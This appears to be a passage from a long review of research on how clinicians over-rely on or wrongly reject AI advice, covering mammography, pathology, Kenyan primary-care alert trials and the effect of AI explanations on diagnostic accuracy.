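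The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Suppose that on the three altered cases, physicians scored 85% with good advice and 62% with bad advice, and would have scored 75% alone. Then 10 points of the 23-point gap would be help that the second group didn't get, and 13 would be harm from the errors. Other studies have found that bad advice can be worse than none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their accuracy without AI. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students missed more dangerous drugs with wrong alerts than with no alerts.

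### Whether a colleague's mistake misleads as much

Zwaan and colleagues, who proposed the four zones for arranging the work, reply that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads doctors. If so, Qazi and colleagues may have measured how doctors respond to bad advice from any source, rather than a particular tendency to trust AI. Their trial doesn't show which, because no group believed its advice came from a person.

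A trial could settle this by giving another group the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. It would also need a group that received the unaltered text under a colleague's name, in case doctors generally follow colleagues more or less readily than ChatGPT. If the planted errors lowered scores by 14 points under either name, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. A much larger drop under ChatGPT's name would be evidence of automation bias. A group with no advice would show how much of the drop came from receiving bad advice and how much from losing good advice.

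The evidence is mixed on whether people defer more to AI or to other people. Second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues overturned an AI's wrong opinions more readily than a radiologist's, although the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, and another study in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's. The tasks differed, so neither comparison can replace a test that gives doctors identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person.

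The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the review any safer, because a patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis suffers the same harm whoever suggested it. The objection matters more when a hospital is choosing between a second opinion from an AI and one from a colleague. The hospital then needs to know how often each is wrong and how readily doctors follow each. One AI tool can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

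### Missed cancers and false alarms

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an early experiment on wrong AI advice in breast screening. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. The scores used BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right score almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, but that group had only five members. Like those from the Qazi trial, these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

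A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The study separated the cancers that the AI missed from its false alarms.

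| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on 14 healthy cases with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found about ten of the 14 cancers alone, but only five or six with an AI that had missed them all. On mammograms where the AI had raised false alarms, readers did better with it than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three false marks on the images.

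A false mark gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject, but when the AI misses a cancer, nothing directs the reader to it. Further imaging can also clear a woman after a false alarm, while a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it causes symptoms or the next screen finds it.

The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, but the changes were small. On cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one point, which hardly seems enough to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. On false alarms, each look lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions didn't change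 how readers looked at the images.

The study can't fully separate the AI's influence from other changes between the two rounds. Everyone read without AI first, so readers could have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in the second round simply because they had become less willing to recall women. The test set was also unusual in that the AI missed 14 of its 40 cancers. The result is a strong warning about what can happen when the AI misses a cancer, but it doesn't measure how many cancers AI-supported screening misses overall.

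Looking less at the rest of the image isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists and found that their accuracy improved with AI support, which drew their attention to suspicious areas and away from the rest of the breast. Looking less at the rest saves time when the AI has marked the right spot, but is dangerous when it hasn't.

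Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should focus on reducing the AI's misses, since readers can dismiss its false alarms. Making the software flag more areas would reduce misses but lengthen reading time. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more.

Less experienced readers may also find false alarms harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. A hospital that sets its AI to flag more areas therefore shouldn't assume that trainees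 will filter out the extra false alarms.

### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues measured the effects of time pressure and experience by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. One form of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

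The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the AI. But in the 67 readings where an expert moved an estimate across the 25% cut-off to agree with the AI, 29 changes were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. So an AI can make a measurement more accurate overall while making the yes-or-no decision worse in cases near the cut-off.

The 38 harmful changes were 7% of all 560 AI-assisted readings. This percentage isn't the chance that an expert will follow wrong advice, because many readings involved no wrong advice or no correct first answer to change. Some experts might also have changed their minds on a second look without AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure how often this happens.

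Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings each. After these changes, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could be chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it.

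More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so this is weak evidence about beginners. Relying less isn't necessarily better, because it can lead experts to reject correct advice.

The experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident during AI-assisted readings tended to rely on it more. Their confidence may have come from the AI, but the study can't show whether the confidence or the reliance came first.

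Experience seems to protect people somewhat, but not enough for senior staff to skip checking the AI's advice. The very experienced readers of brain scans ignored false alarms, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed wrong suggestions. Taib and colleagues' readers had spent years in breast screening and still missed many more cancers when the AI missed them.

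### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. Its two experiments included 223 doctors in total. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, the doctor rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

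The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Useful drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
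| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, they would have seen about 65% of that group recover, compared with 48% of the other group. To discover the mistake, they had to compare treated patients across the two groups. The same thing can happen in a hospital if an AI predicts that some patients will do badly and doctors then give those patients less treatment.

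This doesn't explain the second experiment, where recovery rates were the same in both groups. Most patients recovered with or without the drug, so it looked effective to physicians who didn't compare treated patients with untreated ones. They rated the useless drug as moderately effective even for the group they treated less often.

In the first experiment, the researchers also measured physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought the AI in the experiment was. Neither clearly affected how often the physicians treated each group. Doctors who consider themselves sceptical of AI may therefore be as likely as other doctors to act on its labels.

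Real doctors know more about their patients than a label tells them. The experiment also gave no hint that the AI might be untested, so trusting it at first was reasonable. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, although it didn't explicitly describe the labels as the work of an AI. That gives some support to Zwaan and colleagues, since people may trust any official-looking classification too much.

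Vinas told Digital Health Insights (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026) that training in critical thinking has reduced this kind of mistake. A hospital can also compare recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each AI label and give its doctors the results. Outside an experiment, the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with, so the results can be a reason to suspect the tool but can't prove that it is wrong.

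### A checking routine

The routine below is for cases in which the professional has a realistic chance of improving on the AI.

1. **Write down an answer before opening the AI's.** Tested, with mixed results. Physicians in the research that Columbia DBMI describes deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, but those in Everett and colleagues' trial made no better final decisions by answering first.
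2. **Finish the usual search, including everything the AI left unmarked.** Untested, but it follows from the cancers that Taib and colleagues' readers missed. For a lawyer, it means searching for adverse cases that the memo doesn't mention.
3. **Before switching to the AI's answer, find a fact that supports it in the scan, the patient or the record.** Untested in this form. It counters anchoring and fluent text by sending the doctor back to the original evidence. A general instruction to double-check is probably too weak, since Lyell and colleagues' students had one and still followed wrong alerts.
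4. **If confidence has risen without a new fact, ignore the rise.** Untested. It follows from the residents who grew more confident mainly because they trusted the AI.
5. **When rushed, get a second person to check any serious change that the AI prompted.** Untested as a remedy. Rosbach and colleagues showed only that people rely on AI more under time pressure.
6. **Show a case-specific accuracy rating beside the AI's advice.** Tested, in a trial where such ratings, with a reminder of ChatGPT's overall accuracy, raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).
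7. **Record disagreements and their outcomes, and retest the tool after every update.** Untested as a way to reduce over-reliance. Pesapane recommends the log. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whom Hall quotes, recommends regular local tests because even experienced readers may not notice that an update has made a familiar tool less accurate.

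## Avoiding the rejection of correct advice

Staff who learn to watch for AI's mistakes may also start to reject its correct advice. In the simulations by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

### Why people reject good advice

People learn to ignore software that is usually wrong. An older example is prescribing software that warns of allergies and drug interactions. These alerts follow fixed rules, so they often appear when the danger is trivial or the doctor already knows about it. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. After enough pointless warnings, people click past the next one without reading it, which is known as *alert fatigue*.

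A high override rate doesn't prove that people are rejecting good advice. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study of early mammography software in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, most of which were wrong. They still found 19.5% more cancers after the software arrived, while the share of women they recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Newer software raises fewer false alarms but still raises many. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, an older program falsely marked 83% of 242 mammograms without cancer, and an AI program falsely marked 52%.

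When a disease is rare, a doctor who habitually dismisses AI flags can be right nearly always and still do great harm. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compares radiologists' original readings of X-rays from 93,319 people in Yichang, China, with an AI's later analysis. The AI flagged 13,515 people, of whom 229, or one in 59, had tuberculosis. The radiologists had found only 70 of the 273 confirmed cases. A radiologist who dismissed every AI flag would be right 98% of the time but would miss the 159 extra cases that the AI found. Testing 59 people to find one case may well be worthwhile if the follow-up test is cheap and safe.

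People also give too much weight to their own judgment. A radiologist can see why a shadow looks like an old scar but may get only a score from the AI, so the radiologist's opinion feels better supported even when the AI is more accurate. Physicians in the CORA study had CORA's answer and its sources but still failed to switch in about a third of the cases where only CORA was right.

People who see an AI make a single mistake can lose trust in it for a long time. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this *algorithm aversion*. A lawyer who catches an AI tool inventing a case might stop using it altogether, including for finding missing definitions in a contract, where its suggestions may be good and are easy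 to check. The lawyer has a strong reason to open every citation the tool gives, but the invented case is weak evidence of how well the tool reviews contracts.

Finally, acting on an alert takes effort. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, developed an AI tool to check its clinicians' decisions. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to change them. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so the alert could arrive after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

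### Giving AI too little weight and ignoring overlap

Agarwal and colleagues studied how 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both were based partly on the same image.

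A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how these mistakes interact:

new odds = own odds × (AI's likelihood ratio)^w

The weight, w, is 1 for someone who gives the AI's result its full value and 0 for someone who ignores it. Automation neglect means w is below 1. The likelihood ratio should be calculated from cases that look the same to the radiologist, because only the new information in the AI's result should change the odds. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own uses the AI's overall likelihood ratio instead.

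In a hypothetical example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4). The AI's positive result has an overall likelihood ratio of 9. The radiologist gives it half weight (w = 0.5), which multiplies the odds by 9^0.5 = 3.

| What the AI's result adds | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new information | 9 | 69% | 43% |
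| Mostly what the radiologist has already seen | 2 | 33% | 43% |

The radiologist trusts the AI too little in the first case and too much in the second. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help with the first and make the second worse. It would be more useful to tell them which findings the AI detects that people tend to miss.

The weight people give to AI may also depend on whether they already agree with it. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs, participants who were at least 62% sure that someone was over 21 barely changed their estimate when the AI agreed, although a recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 9 should have raised an estimate of 62% to 94%. Models in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation predicted participants' answers better than a model with a fixed weight, like the one above.

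### Mammograms that only the AI flagged

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram, and a panel discussed any scan that at least one of them flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues reported what happened next to the 5,489 of 54,991 women whose scans were flagged.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
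|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel recalled women flagged only by a radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. But of the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by a radiologist.

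The panel may simply have been good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered, although this looks like distrust of the AI. If the 19 cancers were obvious once the AI had pointed to them, few of the other 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged may have had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers were similarly cautious, suggesting that the AI may respond to signs that radiologists find harder to see. They planned to count the cancers diagnosed later. If at least 45 of those 1,800 women turn out to have had cancer, they were at least as likely to have it as the women the panel recalled when only the two radiologists had flagged the scan.

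The evidence is stronger that the panel gave too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. Only 18 of the 623 women it recalled without an AI flag had cancer. The panel was also more likely to recall a woman flagged by both radiologists but not the AI than one flagged by the AI and one radiologist, though cancer was ten times as common among those recalled in the second group. Two radiologists may raise the same false alarms, so their agreement is less informative than it seems. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study ignored a similar overlap between their own judgments and the AI's.

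The panel should still recall some women without an AI flag. Never recalling them would have spared 605 women without cancer from further tests, but it would have left 18 women with an undetected cancer.

### Rejecting fewer alerts over time

Radiologists may accept more of an AI's flags as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital system, which introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these flags in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

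The rejection rate could have fallen because radiologists learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right, or because they had stopped checking the flags carefully. The rate alone doesn't show which. If 12 of every 100 flags are false, a radiologist who rejects 12 of 100 could be rejecting exactly the false ones, or 12 at random, of which only one or two would be false.

Other results from the study don't settle the question:

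- **Diagnosis rate.** The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the fall in rejections should have added nearly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else had changed. The monthly diagnosis rate showed no clear rise. It varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden one, or the AI may have raised fewer false flags over time.
- **Deaths.** Patients' death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI arrived. The change in rejections affected only about 2% of scans, so even a harmful change might not have shown up.
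- **The most sceptical radiologists.** Among those who disagreed most with the AI, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. This is hard to explain by steadily growing deference, but it describes only a few people.
- **Repeat scans.** Some patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had at first rejected the AI's flag, none of the repeat scans produced the same disagreement. But this doesn't show who was right the first time, because clots can form or dissolve between scans and a radiologist who defers to the AI will also agree with it.

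In a better test, independent experts would reread a sample of flagged scans from the first and later years without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct flags and still reject the false ones, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) would rise without relative self-reliance (RSR) falling. If they had become too deferential, they would accept more false flags as well.

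The same rejection rate can also reflect different habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alert, which brought up the suspicious image. Radiologists who opened the image for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive results, as did those who opened it for about 45%. Those in between, at about 26%, agreed with 91%. The radiologists who opened the fewest images may have been ignoring the AI, while those who opened the most may have been examining its flags closely. A department that reminded both groups to trust the AI would probably be making a mistake with one of them.

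### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest test of an LLM's advice in this area took place at Penda's clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of their patients see *clinical officers*, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the officer can open, and red opens a warning the officer must acknowledge. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

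Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a clinical decision support tool that used GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial included 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts.

| | Red alerts out of 1,000 |
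|---|---|
| **Panel's rating of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| **What the officer did** | |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |
| **Panel's rating of the officer's decision** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

Even if every alert that officers fully followed was good, they failed to fully follow at least 723 of the 918 good alerts. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came after the officer had followed some or all of the advice. In many of these cases, the officer probably fixed one problem and left another, such as by adding a missing test but still prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic.

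Reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement in several things they could count, including correct antibiotic use and treatment of high blood pressure.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers had seen different shares of their patients at each clinic, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving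 of treatment failures, a large effect to expect when treatment failed in only 2% of patients without the tool.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises the better-rated decisions. This fairly describes the reviewers' ratings, but nobody has shown that patients were better off.

### Whether the rejected advice was really good

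The Kenyan panel judged the officers' decisions without examining the patients. An officer may have known, but not recorded, that a patient had already tried the recommended drug or couldn't pay for the test. So some decisions that looked unjustified may have been broken-leg cases.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference seeing the patient makes. At two clinics in Nigeria, community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, received an LLM's comments and then revised the plans. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patients separately and later rated both versions, without being told which was which. For 59 patients, doctors from a teaching hospital also rated the plans from the written notes.

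The teaching-hospital doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans for these patients, and the share fell by 16 percentage points after the LLM's comments. The clinic doctors saw a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers picked these 59 patients because their plans looked especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the effect sizes don't apply to ordinary patients. But the disagreement between the two groups of doctors suggests that reviews of written records can make AI advice look better than it is.

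It is also possible that the teaching-hospital doctors were right. Much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The teaching-hospital doctors were more highly trained and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the clinic doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets.

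The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and they were bad at choosing which ones to follow. They accepted 37% of the helpful recommendations, meaning those that would have brought their plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and 34% of the unhelpful ones, which would have moved it further away. Yet they said the LLM had improved care in 95% of visits. Among the test and prescription recommendations they did not follow, more were clearly unhelpful than clearly helpful. Encouraging them to accept more advice on tests and prescriptions would therefore probably have done more harm than good, though the doctor's plan is an imperfect standard.

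### Getting staff to act on good alerts

Penda had already found that showing officers good alerts was not enough. Korom and colleagues' evaluation covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. About half of the officers used AI Consult. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the evaluation, and its staff helped write it.

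At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then made several changes:

- It sped up the software, so that responses took under three seconds on average.
- It adjusted the rules for red alerts, after early versions had asked for details that its clinics didn't normally record.
- It coached officers to write their notes during the visit, while they could still change the plan.
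- It told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, which could be chance. After the changes, they made 13% fewer. Penda made the changes together, so the evaluation can't show which ones worked, and some of the improvement may have come from officers having more practice by then.

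Officers also began to avoid the alerts. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one of the first checks was red fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to give better care, or learned what to write in their notes to avoid an alert. Independent physicians found fewer errors, but like the software, they saw only the notes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

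Use of a tool can fade quickly without continued effort. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a four-week pilot in which emergency department doctors used an LLM tool less and less, although the pilot found it safe.

Staff who are pushed to follow more alerts will also follow more of the wrong ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when officers used an earlier version of the tool. Officers often ignored the tool, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but they still let through most of its harmful advice. The LLM made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these, or 58%, appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the revised notes fully removed a risk present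 in the officer's first version, so even this earlier version of the tool probably did more good than harm.

The balance was better for the red alerts in the later trial, with about 22 good ones for every unsafe or inappropriate one. Following all of them would be better than following none unless the average bad alert did more than about 22 times as much harm as the average good one did good. But officers can judge each alert individually. Penda's coaching rewarded officers for clearing red alerts, which also rewarded them for following the bad ones. A clinic could instead ask officers to give a reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved, and count a good reason as a success.

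## Using explanations and confidence signals

Many AI tools now show a signal beside the answer, such as a written explanation, a heat map, a percentage or a coloured light like Penda's. The signal helps users decide whether to follow the answer only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, so that users accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. A signal that makes every answer more convincing raises relative AI reliance (RAIR) but lowers relative self-reliance (RSR).

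Researchers have to include wrong advice to tell whether explanations help users check the AI's advice or merely persuade them to take it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays better when the AI marked the area behind its diagnosis. But according to *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, so the marks may have had either effect. Users' opinions don't distinguish the two effects either. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations made dermatologists trust the AI more, but a misleading explanation could also do that.

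### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps when checking it is easier than solving the case unaided. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. If an AI tool gives a lawyer a filing deadline and quotes the rule and the date the period began, the lawyer can check both in a few minutes. A radiologist who reads that a shadow is "suspicious because its edge is irregular" has to examine the edge and decide how much it matters, which is most of the work of reading the scan.

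People also weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. Across five studies, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance more when they made the AI's mistake obvious, and that people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations are therefore likely to fail on the tasks where people most need help spotting errors.

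### Skin photographs shown to lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of displaying an AI's predictions in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Every participant saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

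| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. None of them helped lay people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4V generated explanations to justify a separate image model's predictions, including the wrong ones. When that model misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, the explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see that a mole is lopsided but doesn't know how lopsided a harmless one can be.

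The LLM explanation still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it produced about 3.7 extra right answers for each extra mistake. That is a good result if all mistakes are equally bad, but a poor one if the extra mistakes are missed melanomas and the extra right answers mostly spare people a needless appointment.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the most of any display, and the LLM explanation raised it by 17.7, the least. The difference between these two gains could be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from 21 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4 points in favour of the explanation.

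Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. But physicians who were nearly always wrong unaided had little accuracy to lose, because following bad advice from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't change the score.

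The experiments also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing it first led to worse results in both groups when the AI was wrong. They classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians with LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. That measure partly reflects skill, because a physician who ignored the AI but was right on only 11.5% of cases would get two such photographs wrong 78% of the time and count as deferential. Final accuracy across all cases was about the same in either order, much as Everett and colleagues found with GPT-4. The case for answering before seeing the AI's answer is therefore strongest where the AI's errors are dangerous.

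### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Radiologists, by contrast, did best with a long explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

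| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute to chance, and its plausible range was 5 to 19 points.

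Radiologists who saw the list did badly when its top diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Some of the difference may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

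Radiologists accepted fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as many as with the short answer, so Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the reasoning helped them spot errors holds only against the list. Much of the reasoning's advantage over the short answer seems to come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists accepting more of its right answers. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured it. The value of the explanation itself is therefore less certain than the 12-point gain suggests.

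The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a small benefit from explanations would fit both. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians' results are compatible with the LLM explanation being up to 4 points better than the bare prediction. In the radiology trial, step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7 points, but the true advantage could be well under 1 point.

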